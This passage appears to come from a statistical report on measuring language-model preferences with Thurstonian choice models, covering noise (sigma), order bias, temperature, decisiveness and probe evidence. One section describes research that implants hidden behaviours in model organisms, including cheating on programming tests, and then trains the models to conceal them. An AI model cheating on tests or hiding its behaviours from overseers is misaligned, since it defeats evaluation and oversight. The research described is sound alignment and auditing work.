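His test compares the results of two options, such as the English and the Canadians, against the same opponents. For each opponent, the researcher plots the English normal score against the Canadian one. Case V divides every distance by the same denominator, so the two scores always differ by the same amount, and the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. If the English have a larger sigma than the Canadians, their distances are divided by larger denominators, which compresses their scores and makes the slope less than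 1. Thurstone found that the best-fitting lines in his data did not have a slope of 1.

He then estimated each sigma from the spread of an option's normal scores, using the average sigma as his unit. A narrower spread implies a larger sigma. The scores for the English had a standard deviation of 0.426, so his formula gives them a sigma about 1.31 times the average (own calculation from his figures).

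Allowing for unequal sigmas improved the fit. Case V, which assumes equal sigmas, predicted that 82.5% of pupils would prefer Canadians to Spaniards, and 79.9% did, a gap of 0.026 between the predicted and observed proportions. Over all pairs, the average gap was 0.0355 under Case V and 0.0249 under Case III, which lets sigmas differ. In a group of 250 with a split of 80 to 20, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.02 (own calculation), so it could account for most of the gap under Case III.

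However, Case III would tend to fit a little better even if all the true sigmas were equal, because its extra sigmas can fit chance errors in the data. Thurstone warned that the errors in his estimated dispersions were "undoubtedly large". A fairer comparison would fit both cases to some of the pairs and test their predictions on the rest. The slope test needs options that have been compared with many of the same alternatives. *How AI Systems Think About Education*, for example, meets this requirement because it covers every pair.

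### A chooser with no fixed value

If people construct their preferences when asked, the utility μ is only an average of many constructed values, not a value they try to report with each choice. Sigma then describes a real feature of the chooser, and better questions would not reduce it to zero.

The difference between this view and measurement error is unusually clear in language models. Suppose researchers can read a model's answer probabilities and find that it chooses the kayak with 70% probability under a particular prompt. They then know everything about how the model will answer that prompt, yet its answer still varies. If the model has a fixed preference, it has to be found elsewhere, perhaps in the average over many wordings or in the network's internal activity.

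Mazeika and colleagues use all three interpretations. They introduce random utilities because real systems may be noisy or inconsistent, which suggests that sigma describes measurement error. Their formula assigns the variation to the outcomes being compared. When they find that larger language models are more consistent, they conclude that the choosers, the models themselves, have changed.

An experiment could help distinguish the interpretations, given an anchor that makes sigmas comparable. If the question causes the noise, a better question should reduce sigma for all options. If one option is ambiguous, a more precise description of it should reduce its sigma without changing the others. If the chooser itself varies, neither change should remove the variation.

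### Sigma and the standard error

The standard error of a utility measures the typical error in its estimate that comes from having a limited number of answers. Unlike sigma, it shrinks as the researcher collects more answers. Suppose one researcher asks a language model to choose between the kayak and the storage account 10 times, another asks 1,000 times, and the kayak wins 70% of the trials in both experiments. With sigma set to 1, the results are as follows (own calculation).

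| Answers | Kayak chosen | Utility difference | Standard error of the difference | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 1 |

The researcher can't be sure which option has the higher utility after ten answers, but can be practically sure after a thousand. The language model still chooses the storage account in 30% of trials. The ratio of the utility difference to sigma is the same in both rows.

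Reading the answer probabilities directly is equivalent to asking each prompt infinitely many times. This removes the sampling error, but the Thurstonian model still needs a sigma because the probabilities are not all 0 or 1.

Small samples can make an indifferent chooser seem to have preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report an "average confidence", the share of answers that go to the more popular option in each pair, averaged over pairs. In their test, a simulated chooser that picked A or B by coin flip scored 58.7% instead of 50%, because 20 flips seldom split 10 to 10. The expected score from chance alone is 58.8% for 20 flips and 51.3% for 1,000 (own calculation). GPT-4o scored 90.3%, far more than chance could explain, but a language model's score of 60% would be hard to distinguish from random choice.

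A thousand answers to one prompt give a small standard error for the choice proportion under that prompt. Collecting more answers to that prompt does not give an equally precise estimate of the proportion under a different wording.

### One observer or many

Sigma means something different in Case I, where one observer judges repeatedly, than in Case II, where each member of a group judges once. Of the groups that the Chicago pupils judged, Jews had the largest sigma, and Thurstone concluded that the pupils' attitudes varied more toward them than toward any other group. Each pupil judged each pair only once, so we can't tell from the data whether any one pupil would have answered differently the next day.

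Thurstone later became more cautious about groups. He wrote that researchers can hardly assume a group's values for foods such as artichokes or oysters follow a normal curve, because the shape depends on who is in the group. He preferred to assume only that one person's repeated judgments follow a normal curve. After fitting the scale this way, researchers could check whether the group's values were normal, skewed or two-peaked. He did not think Case I was ordinarily feasible.

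Language models remove much of that difficulty. A model can answer the same prompt a thousand times without tiring, and it has no memory of its earlier answers if each trial is a new conversation. Repeating one prompt is therefore like repeatedly testing Thurstone's single observer, while using many different prompts is like testing a group, with each prompt standing in for one member.

Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings, asks each one 100 times, and finds that the kayak wins 700 of the 1,000 trials. The kayak might have a 70% chance of winning under every wording, or it might always win under seven wordings and never under the other three. The variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases, but differences between wordings account for none of it in the first case and all of it in the second (own calculation). Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they record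 which wording produced each answer.

The main experiments by Mazeika and colleagues fall between these extremes. They collected ten answers for each of the two orders of the options, which is like collecting ten answers from each of two observers.

They also had a language model answer as various politicians, and here the comparison with a group is much closer. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those of Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. Pooling all the politicians' answers would tend to produce large sigmas for the outcomes they disagreed about, even if each simulated politician was perfectly consistent. The sigmas would depend on which politicians the researcher included.

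### Do preferences emerge with scale?

The interpretation of sigma matters most in a dispute about why larger language models choose more consistently. Mazeika and colleagues found that their fitted utilities better predicted choices left out of the fit for language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Preference cycles, in which a language model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. They concluded that coherent preferences emerge with scale, which implies that small language models have little coherent preference to measure.

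In an online discussion of the paper, a critic suggested instead that even small language models may represent the preferences of the assistant character they play, and that forced-choice questions may work better on larger models. Sigma would then be large in small models because the measurement is poor.

Choices that look random can't show whether sigma describes the measurement, the option or the chooser. Li and Xu note that as sigma grows without limit, every choice probability approaches one half and the answers carry no information about utility differences. A small language model would give the same answers if it had no preferences or if the question failed to elicit the ones it had.

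The paper's chart "Utility Variance Decreases With Scale" plots how much utilities differ among each language model and the four others closest to it in MMLU score. One participant in the discussion cited the chart as evidence that sigma falls, but it does not show this, because five language models could agree on every utility and still each have a large sigma.

The paper's defenders had better evidence from inside the networks. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, which estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the activations its description produced. In the smaller language models, these predictions matched the choices little better than chance, but in larger ones they did almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. One defender thought this straightforwardly refuted the critic,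 because the probes should have found any preferences that small models had but failed to express in their answers.

The refutation is less secure than that, because Mazeika and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the language models' own choices. If the question produces noisy answers, both the training data and the test data are noisy. Suppose a small language model has a real preference in every pair, but the preference raises the chance of the matching answer only to 52%. Even a probe that recovered every preference would agree with the majority of 20 answers in only 58% of pairs, excluding ties (own calculation). Both sides should therefore expect accuracy near chance.

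Another objection was that a larger network offers more probes to choose from, so probes might improve with scale for almost any property. The defender replied that larger language models generally have better internal representations, and saw no reason why representations of values should have to improve faster than others. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that preferences develop along with other abilities, but it also makes the probe results less distinctive, because they would look much the same if large networks were simply easier to probe.

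Gilg and colleagues provide stronger probe evidence for two large language models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They trained their probes on one run of choices and tested them on an independent run with different tasks. They also changed the models' choices by steering, which means pushing a network's activations along the direction the probe had found. This effect is hard to explain if the probe merely picked up a side effect of the question. Neither model is small, so the results don't show whether small models lack a similar internal direction.

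Control questions would help to separate the two explanations. Researchers could use the same A-or-B format to ask a small language model questions with known answers, such as which of two outcomes involves more money. If the model failed, the format would be an obstacle, and its random choices would be only weak evidence that it had no preferences. If it answered reliably but still chose at random when asked which outcome it preferred, Mazeika and colleagues' explanation would become more plausible.

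Researchers could also look for faint preferences that 20 answers would miss. With 10,000 answers, a choice proportion of 52% would lie four standard errors above one half (own calculation). A single result like this could come from a quirk of the wording, but if the small language model favored the same outcomes under many unrelated wordings, it would be hard to argue that it has no preferences. To test for causation, researchers could train a probe on its choices averaged across those wordings, then check whether steering the model along the probe's direction changes its answers to new wordings.

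## How can sigma be compared between elicitation settings?

The language model in the earlier example chose A over B in 69% of trials, B over C in 69%, and A over C in 84%. Suppose those answers came from a short, plain prompt, and the researcher then places the same question within several pages of unrelated text. Under this cluttered prompt, the model chooses A over B in 60% of trials, B over C in 60%, and A over C in 69%. All three normal scores have halved, from 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 under the plain prompt to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

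The ranking is still A, B, C and the scores still add up, so Case V fits both sets of answers. The clutter may have doubled sigma, or the model may have become more indifferent, with its utilities half as far apart and sigma unchanged. It may also be some of each.

| What the clutter did | Sigma | Utilities of A, B and C | Predicted choice proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 2 | 1.41, 0.71, 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% |
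| Weakened the preferences | 1 | 0.71, 0.35, 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% |
| Some of each | 1.41 | 1.00, 0.50, 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% |

The choices determine only the ratio of utility gaps to sigma. This ratio is the same in all three rows, so we could not distinguish the rows by collecting more answers.

The same ambiguity causes trouble when developers train language models with Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Its coefficient β acts as an inverse noise scale. The training loss depends on β only through the product of β and the preference margin, which is how much more the model favours the better response than it did before training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found runs with nearly identical loss curves in which one model had moved several times as far from its starting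 point as another. Kruzhilov could tell the runs apart by measuring that movement directly from the models' probabilities. A researcher who has only choices can't do this, and needs an anchor, which is an assumption about what stayed the same.

### Equal spread of utilities

The simplest anchor is to assume that the utilities are equally spread out in both settings. The researcher fits each setting separately with sigma set to 1, calculates the standard deviation of the fitted utilities, and attributes any difference to noise. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.58 under the plain prompt and 0.29 under the cluttered one, so the researcher would report that sigma has doubled.

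Giving the utilities the same average in both settings is not enough to make sigma comparable, because it fixes the zero of the scale but not its unit. For example, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fits utilities separately for each language model and each domain of outcomes, then centres each set on zero. A utility of 1 may still represent different strengths of preference in two models.

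Equal spread is a reasonable assumption when the change is superficial, such as a few typing errors, but not when a system prompt changes how much the model cares about the options. If the prompt told the model that none of the options mattered, its choice probabilities would approach 50%. Under this anchor, that would appear as a very large sigma rather than as weak preferences.

The method also needs similar amounts of data in each setting, because sampling error increases the spread of the fitted utilities. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the typical error in a utility is 0.5, the fitted utilities will have a standard deviation of about 1.12 (own calculation). A setting with fewer answers will therefore look less noisy than it is.

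Replies that break the required format can have the opposite effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unparseable reply as half a vote for each option. This favours neither option, but it pulls every choice proportion towards 50%. If one reply in ten were unparseable, a true choice proportion of 84% would be measured as about 81%, and sigma would appear to grow by 15% (own calculation). A prompt that only confuses the model about how to answer could therefore seem to make its preferences noisier.

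### A joint fit

A more demanding anchor is to assume that every option has the same utility in both settings. The researcher fits all the answers together, with one set of utilities and a separate sigma for each setting s:

P(i over j in setting s) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σₛ√2))

If we fix the unit by setting the plain prompt's sigma to 1, the fit in the example gives a sigma of 2 for the cluttered prompt. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* uses the same structure, with agents in place of settings.

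Unlike equal spread, this assumption can be tested against the choices. If only sigma changes, all the normal scores must shrink or stretch by the same factor. Suppose the cluttered prompt had instead produced 69% for A over B, 50% for B over C, and 69% for A over C. A change in sigma alone could not leave the score for A over B as it was and reduce the score for B over C to zero, so the clutter must have brought the utilities of B and C together. A change in sigma also cannot reverse a preference, because a larger sigma moves a proportion towards 50% but never past it.

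With real data, the researcher compares the joint fit, which uses common utilities, with separate fits that give each setting its own. For 500 options and two settings, the separate fits need 998 free numbers and the joint fit needs 500, so the separate fits will always match the data at least as well. If the joint fit is correct, twice the difference in log-likelihood should be about 498 by chance, and a value above about 550 would count against it at the usual 5% level (own calculation). This calculation assumes plenty of answers per option. It may be safer to leave some pairs out of the fits and check whether separate utilities predict them better than common ones do. This check also helps with very large samples, where the likelihood test will reject common utilities over differences too small to matter.

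There is evidence that common utilities are often a bad assumption. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examined choices between two names, two cities or two numbers under many different prompts. In all 21 distributions it tested, choices differed between prompts by more than chance would produce (p < 0.001). This result alone doesn't rule out common utilities, since a difference in noise alone would also change the proportions.

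One prompt asks which of the two options the model would put first. The model overwhelmingly picks the name or city that comes first alphabetically, or the smaller number, so the wording has changed what the question is about. If the other prompts' utilities were unrelated to alphabetical order, a joint fit could accommodate these answers only by giving this prompt a huge sigma, even though the answers are very consistent. It is therefore worth fitting each setting separately before interpreting its sigma in a joint fit. If a setting has a small sigma with its own utilities but a large one with the common utilities, it has changed the preferences rather than made them noisier.

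### Money as a yardstick

Researchers can also use an outside quantity, such as money, as the unit. Suppose that under the plain prompt a model chooses a kayak over $500 in 69% of trials, and over $1,000 in 31%. The normal scores are about 0.5 and −0.5, so an extra $500 lowers the score by 1. If value is roughly proportional to dollars over this range, the kayak is worth about $750, the standard deviation of the difference is about $500, and sigma is $500/√2, or about $354.

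Suppose that under the cluttered prompt, the model chooses the kayak over $500 in 60% of trials and over $1,000 in 40%. The extra $500 now changes the normal score by only 0.5, so sigma is about $707. The kayak is still worth $750 (own calculations). Sigma has therefore doubled, provided an extra $500 matters as much to the model under both prompts.

The researcher should compare the sums of money with the kayak rather than with each other. On the fitted scale, $1,000 would beat $500 only 84% of the time, but any sensible chooser takes the larger sum almost every time. Case V fails for such pairs because one option plainly dominates the other, and including them would make sigma look far too small.

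Utility need not be proportional to dollars. Li and Xu describe a scale on which the lowest level of a quantity has a utility of 0 and the highest has a utility of 1. The choices determine the utilities at several points in between, and straight lines join the points. With $0 and $10,000 as the ends, a researcher could estimate from the choices how quickly the utility of extra money declines, and then state sigma as a fraction of the utility difference between $0 and $10,000.

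The number of lives saved could play the same role as a sum of money. Before using it, the researcher should check that utility at least rises with the number. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* checks this by calculating, for each religion, country or animal species, the rank correlation between the number saved and the fitted utility. However, a rank correlation tests only the order of the utilities, and the anchor also requires their spacing to stay the same between settings.

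Money is a weak anchor because its value to the model can change between settings. For example, if a system prompt tells the model that it is a billionaire, an extra $500 may stop mattering to it. Sigma measured in dollars would then rise for every option, even for options the model chooses between as consistently as before.

### How many choices are needed

Even a doubling of sigma is hard to detect with one pair of options. To tell 69% from 60% with an 80% chance of success, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 440 choices in each setting. A and C are further apart, so doubling sigma lowers their proportion from 84% to 69%, and about 120 choices in each setting are enough to detect the change (own calculations).

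Pairs that split evenly give no information about a change in sigma, because they split evenly whatever sigma is. Very lopsided pairs give little, because the model picks the same option almost every time. A choice is most informative about sigma when the pair splits about 94 to 6 (own calculation). Data sets like that of Mazeika and colleagues, who sought out close pairs, are therefore poor for comparing noise between settings, although close pairs are good for estimating the distances between options.

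Pooling many pairs reduces the number of choices needed per pair. If a researcher already knows which option is the favourite in each of 44 pairs, and all the gaps are as wide as the one between A and B, ten choices per pair in each setting give the required 440. A joint fit needs somewhat more because it also estimates the utilities from the same answers. Detecting a change in sigma as small as a 10% increase would still take about 4,200 choices in each setting, even if all the pairs split about 84 to 16 (own calculation).

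### Decisiveness

Researchers who don't want to commit to an anchor can report a number that depends only on the ratio of utility gaps to sigma, such as decisiveness. Decisiveness is the average of |2P − 1| over all pairs, where P is the fitted probability of choosing one option over the other. Each pair's value is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain choice. In the example, decisiveness falls from 0.48 under the plain prompt to 0.26 under the cluttered one.

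The measure comes from *your model organisms might be fried*, which calls it μ-decisiveness and describes it as a score from 0 to 1, with 1 being the most coherent. The post gives no formula. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, which adopted the measure, defines it as the average above. It fits Case V to 12,500 comparisons among 500 items, then averages over all 124,750 pairs, including pairs the model was never asked to compare. The "strength" measure of Wang and colleagues applies the same idea on a different scale by averaging the distance of win probabilities from 50%.

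Decisiveness has a simple formula when the utilities follow a normal distribution (own derivation). If the utilities have standard deviation τ, the gap between two options picked at random is normal with standard deviation τ√2. Case V divides this gap by σ√2, so the √2 cancels. The choice probability for a random pair is therefore Φ(aZ), where a = τ/σ and Z is a standard normal variable, and decisiveness is the average of |2Φ(aZ) − 1|.

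For any positive t, 2Φ(t) − 1 is the probability that a standard normal variable X lies between −t and t. Decisiveness is therefore the probability that |X| is less than a|Z|, where X and Z are independent. Now treat Z and X as the coordinates of a point on a plane. Two independent standard normal variables have a circular distribution, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The condition holds when the line from the origin to the point makes an angle of less than arctan(a) with the Z axis. That angle is equally likely to take any value from 0 to π/2 (90 degrees), which gives

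decisiveness = (2/π) · arctan(τ/σ)

Decisiveness is 0.5 when sigma equals τ, 0.30 when sigma is twice τ, and 0.70 when sigma is half τ. Solving the formula for the ratio of noise to spread gives σ/τ = 1 / tan(π · decisiveness / 2), so readers can calculate this ratio from a published decisiveness score.

The formula also shows why decisiveness depends on the items. If sigma is 1 for both sets, a set of similar items with a τ of 0.3 gives a decisiveness of 0.19, and a varied set with a τ of 3 gives 0.80, even though the language model's choices are equally noisy in both. Adding a few hundred disasters and miracles to a list of household goods would therefore make any model look more decisive. A reader of *your model organisms might be fried* had good reason to ask what distribution of questions the team had used.

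The formula also depends on the items' utilities being normally distributed. For example, half of the items could be equally good and the other half equally bad, with the model always choosing a good item over a bad one. About half of all pairs would then be exact ties, so decisiveness would be about 0.5. The formula would give a sigma as large as τ, even though the model has no noise in the pairs where it has a preference.

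Scores on different item sets are therefore not comparable, but which of two models scores higher may be the same across sets. Wang and colleagues measured preference strength in 20 language models on Quora questions and on professional tasks. More capable models tended to have stronger preferences on both sets, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.55. *your model organisms might be fried* found that decisiveness rises with capability within model families, but that the relationship is not monotonic among the strongest models from different families.

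### Decisiveness after fine-tuning

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* used decisiveness to measure the damage done by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Researchers generate thousands of documents that describe an invented reality, then train a language model on them until it behaves as though they were true. They usually do this to a finished chat model. The paper proposes "grafting", which trains the model on the documents before it has learned to act as an assistant, then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished model.

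The researchers gave two open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, four separate hidden behaviors, including a strong concern for animal welfare and a habit of cheating on programming tests. The table gives average decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, with σ/τ in brackets. The σ/τ values were calculated for this report from the formula, which assumes normally distributed utilities.

| Language model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After grafting |
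|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 (0.61) | 33.4 (1.73) | 44.5 (1.19) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 (0.24) | 41.6 (1.31) | 73.3 (0.45) |

Ordinary fine-tuning nearly tripled Qwen's ratio of noise to spread and multiplied Llama's by more than five. Grafting roughly doubled the ratio in both models, although it lowered Qwen's decisiveness score by 21 points and Llama's by only 11.5. Near the top of the decisiveness scale, a small drop in score can correspond to a large proportional increase in noise.

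These ratios don't establish that sigma rose, because the paper fixes sigma at 1 in every fit, so the loss of decisiveness appears as utilities moving closer together. If we instead assume that the spread of utilities stayed the same, the same numbers mean that the fine-tuned Qwen is nearly three times as noisy. The researchers interpret the loss as damage to how consistently a model asserts its preferences, rather than a legitimate shift in what it prefers. But a model that had become more indifferent to the 500 items would get the same score even if its ranking of them were perfectly consistent, so low decisiveness can't show by itself that preferences have become incoherent.

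A changed answer format could also lower decisiveness. The hidden behaviors come from AuditBench, a collection of model organisms. One of its developers replied to the post *your model organisms might be fried* that they had trained their Qwen organisms in a new chat format without reasoning, and that this probably explained the broken reasoning the post described. A mismatch between that format and the preference questions might also make the choices noisier. This mismatch is unlikely to be the main explanation for the scores in the table, because *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* recorded those scores after training on documents alone, before any training on conversations.

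Grafted Llama models expressed the intended behaviors much less than ordinarily fine-tuned ones, averaging 42.5 out of 100 against 74.6, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger expression often goes with more damage. Grafting might therefore preserve preferences only because it has less effect on the model, but two other results count against this explanation. Further training to conceal the behaviors shrank the difference in expression to about 2 points, yet the grafted Llama models were still more decisive by 11.9 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught Qwen false facts and compared a grafted model with an ordinarily fine-tuned one that believed them about equally strongly. The grafted model scored 60.1 on decisiveness and the ordinarily fine-tuned model scored 33.1.

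Grafting also preserved more decisiveness than ordinary fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model. Decisiveness fell from 67.7 to 63.4 after grafting and to 56.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. This evidence is weaker because the researchers tried only one behavior and one training run.

When decisiveness scores are very low, differences of a few points are weak evidence about preferences. In another experiment, the researchers did the assistant training themselves, on a much smaller scale than a commercial developer would. Their models scored 18 with no hidden behavior, 14 after grafting and 11 after ordinary fine-tuning. With this number of comparisons in random order, a model that had no preferences and always chose the first option would score about 16 (own calculation), because some items would come first more often than others by chance.

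### Temperature

Temperature is a special case because we can calculate its effect on the noise in advance. When a language model answers with a single token, the log-odds of answering A instead of B are the difference between the two answers' scores divided by the temperature, so doubling the temperature doubles the noise.

A model that gives 69%, 69% and 84% at temperature 1 will give 60%, 60% and 70% at temperature 2 (own calculation). These are almost the same proportions as under the cluttered prompt. Because we know that the software changed only the random draw, we can tell whether sigma doubled or the utilities moved closer together, which we couldn't do with the cluttered prompt.

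Mazeika and colleagues found near-perfect correlations between utilities fitted at different temperatures, as we should expect if temperature only rescales the noise. They did not report the same check for the sigmas, so their result is not evidence that sigma is the same at every temperature.

Researchers could also use temperature to test the joint fit. They could collect answers at temperatures 0.5, 1 and 2, fit common utilities with one sigma per temperature, and check whether sigma doubles at each step. If it doesn't, some of the variation comes from a source other than the random draw.

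Two language models sampled at the same temperature can differ in how noisy their choices are. *How AI Systems Think About Education* used temperature 1, the default, to capture the model's natural variability, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. But training determines how far apart a model's scores for possible answers are. If fine-tuning doubled every difference between those scores, the model would behave at temperature 1 as it previously did at 0.5.

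The simple rule for temperature works only if the two answer letters have nearly all the probability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* found that this condition can fail for questions about whether something is real or fictional. In four of the seven question formats on Qwen, the two expected answers together typically had less than 5% of the probability. The relative probabilities of the two answers had a correlation of 0.974 with sampled replies, but sampling widened the measured gap between real and made-up things by 19.4 points for the grafted Qwen models and by 8.8 points for the ordinary ones. These questions were about beliefs, but preference questions could have the same problem. A comparison of sigma between settings should therefore use sampled answers in both or probabilities in both.

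Pooling the two orders of the options can also break the rule. Suppose a model's score for the kayak is 0.8 higher than for the storage account, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 3. At temperature 1, the model picks the kayak 98% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, an average of 54%. At temperature 2, the average is 56% (own calculation). Raising the temperature weakens the effect of position more than it weakens the effect of the preference, so the fitted sigma goes down.

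At temperature zero, a model picks the same letter every time, whether the scores differ by 0.01 or by 10. *Mind the Gap* uses this setting and concludes that its rankings of values, which are stable across identical runs, reflect "genuine model propensities" and not sampling noise. But identical runs at temperature zero should agree even when a preference is weak, so their agreement is poor evidence of its strength. The paper also uses five differently worded templates for each pair of values, and the answers to these are more informative. A sigma fitted to them would measure how much the wording matters, while one fitted to the same templates at temperature 1 would also include variation from sampling.

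The rule for temperature fails if the model reasons before answering. Temperature then affects every token of the reasoning, which may have already determined the answer before the model gives it. Suppose 69% of the model's chains of reasoning favour A and the rest favour B, each with log-odds of 8 for the option it favours. Raising the temperature of only the final token from 1 to 2 lowers the share of A answers from 69% to 68%, whereas the rule predicts 60% (own calculation). A higher temperature during the reasoning might change which arguments the model comes up with, but no simple formula predicts the effect. It could make the choices more even or less even, or make the reasoning incoherent.

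Reading the probabilities of the first answer token is also a doubtful method for models that normally reason before answering. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* measured two versions of OLMo-3-32B that share the same early training. The Instruct version, which answers directly, has a decisiveness of 61.3, and the Think version, which normally reasons first, has 33.2. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the Think version has about 2.5 times as much noise relative to the spread of its utilities (own calculation). But the researchers suspected that the chat format and its thinking tokens had distorted the Think version's answers to questions about beliefs, and the same problem may affect its preference scores. Letting the Think version finish reasoning before recording its answer would show how much of the gap comes from asking it to answer too soon.

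## Which systematic effects are counted as noise?

Case V can account for choices only through the utilities and sigma. A language model that always answers "A" or refuses certain tasks behaves predictably, but no set of utilities describes those patterns. The fit therefore treats them as random variation, and sigma grows.

In the online discussion of *Utility Engineering*, one reader saw nothing wrong with counting order effects as noise, since they are just one of many factors that make up sigma. That is fair if the aim is only to predict pooled answers. But it misleads anyone who reads sigma as a measure of how settled a preference is, because a model can have a settled preference and still strongly tend to pick one answer letter.

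The effect of option order can easily be larger than the random variation between identical requests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured both for JEV, a model that the paper compares with language models on replications of political science studies. When the researchers repeated 493 identical requests, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. When they swapped the order of the two options, it changed its winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another, about six times as often as when they repeated a request.

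### Order effects

Suppose an option gets a fixed bonus b whenever it comes first. Write d for the utility difference μᵢ − μⱼ, and s for σ√2, the standard deviation of the noise in the difference. The model then picks option i with probability Φ((d + b)/s) when i comes first and Φ((d − b)/s) when it comes second. Averaging over both orders gives

P(i over j) = ½[Φ((d + b)/s) + Φ((d − b)/s)]

This average is still 50% when the options are equally good, which is why researchers swap the order. But the curve is now flatter around that point. Its slope at d = 0 has shrunk by a factor of exp(−b²/2s²), so a fit to closely matched pairs will overstate the noise by a factor of

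exp(b²/2s²)

(own derivation). The factor is 1.13 when b is half of s, 1.65 when b equals s, and 7.4 when b is twice s.

Suppose the model in the earlier example with options A, B and C gives whichever option comes first a bonus equal to s. It now picks A over B 93% of the time when A comes first and 31% when A comes second, which averages to 62% instead of 69%. Its average for A over C falls from 84% to 74%. The normal scores for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.64, so the first two still almost add up to the third. Case V fits the pooled counts well and gives the same ranking as before, but its estimate of sigma is about 60% higher (own calculation).

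Some recent models still show order effects. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked four models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Order had almost no effect on GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemma4-31B, but reversing it changed the winner in nearly half of the decisive comparisons for Claude-Sonnet-5 and Qwen3.8-27B. The paper counts a pair as a tie when the two orders produce different winners, and acknowledges that this pulls scores towards 50%. Differences in pooled sigma between these four models could therefore reflect how strongly order affects each one.

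The effect of position on a model's choices also depends on the task, and can change from run to run. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analysed 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Position decided from 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. GPT-3.5, choosing between film summaries, took the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another of the same comparison on the same day.

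An average bias near zero doesn't rule out order effects. JEV favoured the second option by 3.6 percentage points in one study and had almost no average bias in the other, yet it switched winners about equally often in both. In the study with almost no average bias, JEV must have favoured the first option in some pairs and the second in others. A fit with one b for all pairs would miss most of these effects.

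Where the bias is reasonably constant, researchers can estimate b instead of averaging it away. *DIAL* (2026) does this for language models that judge pairs of responses, using a Bradley–Terry model with a separate order term for each judge. Researchers can distinguish the order term from the scores unless some set of scores would have the same effect in every comparison. For example, a researcher might compare only A with B, always listing A first, and B with C, always listing B first. A bonus for first place would then have the same effect as scores that fall by equal steps from A to B to C. Asking either pair in both orders would separate the two explanations (own example).

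The bonus may belong to the letter A rather than to first place, and swapping the options can't show which, because the letter A stays on top. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this dispute, cites evidence that the letter usually matters more. It also cites a preference for A across 43 models that persisted when the options were shuffled. A researcher can separate the two effects by printing option B above option A in half of the prompts. Researchers can also replace the letters, as in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which combines both orders with several wordings and random identifiers.

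Letting the model reason first doesn't reliably reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster measured this bias in four open-weight models choosing between financial portfolios, with and without written reasoning. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of expected return when the model answered immediately, and about 14 when it reasoned. With reasoning, the effect of position relative to return grew in all four models, by factors of 1.6 to 3.2, and in Qwen 3 8B the bias also changed direction (own calculations from their estimates).

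### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects carry information about preferences. When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it answers A in both orders, but it consistently prefers $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o has a sensible preference and answers A when it is indifferent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer B in such cases. If they are right, averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a choice proportion of 50%, which is correct for an indifferent model.

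The main evidence offered for interpreting order effects as indifference is that, across many language models, fits that average over both orders predict held-out choices much better than fits that don't. This is a good reason to average but weak evidence of indifference, because averaging would also improve the predictions if the bonus for A were just a response bias unrelated to preference.

The car example has the same weakness. A constant bonus for A that outweighs the utility difference at $3,000 but not at $1,000 or $10,000 would produce exactly the answers that GPT-4o gave. Critics online preferred this kind of explanation. They pointed to cases where the order of the options affected the answer more than the options themselves did, and inferred that the preferences were weak.

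A strong bonus can hide a strong preference, so that inference doesn't follow either. One commenter reported that when GPT-4o-mini chose between receiving $30 and saving a stranger's life, it gave the money a 68% probability in one order and the life a 99.999% probability in the other. Averaging the two probabilities for the life gives only 66%. Averaging their log-odds instead, which cancels the bonus, gives more than 99% (own calculation). These numbers are only an illustration, since the commenter got different probabilities in later runs and the paper's first author could not reproduce the result.

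A researcher can decide between the two accounts by checking whether the bonus exists only in pairs with close utilities. An indifference marker should vanish once the model has a clear preference, whereas a constant bonus should remain but no longer change which option wins. Suppose option A has a constant bonus of 3 in log-odds, and GPT-4o prefers $10,000 to the car by 6. It will choose the money 99.99% of the time when the money is option A and 95% of the time when it is option B. Even with the money as option B, a sample of ten answers would all favor the money about 60% of the time (own calculation). To detect the bonus, the researcher therefore needs either many more answers or the answer probabilities themselves.

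Buchanan and Foster came close to running this test on seven open-weight models. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, position decided none of 1,260 comparisons. It decided 14% when the models had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had equal fitted utility. The choices alone seem to support Mazeika and colleagues, but a constant bonus would produce the same pattern.

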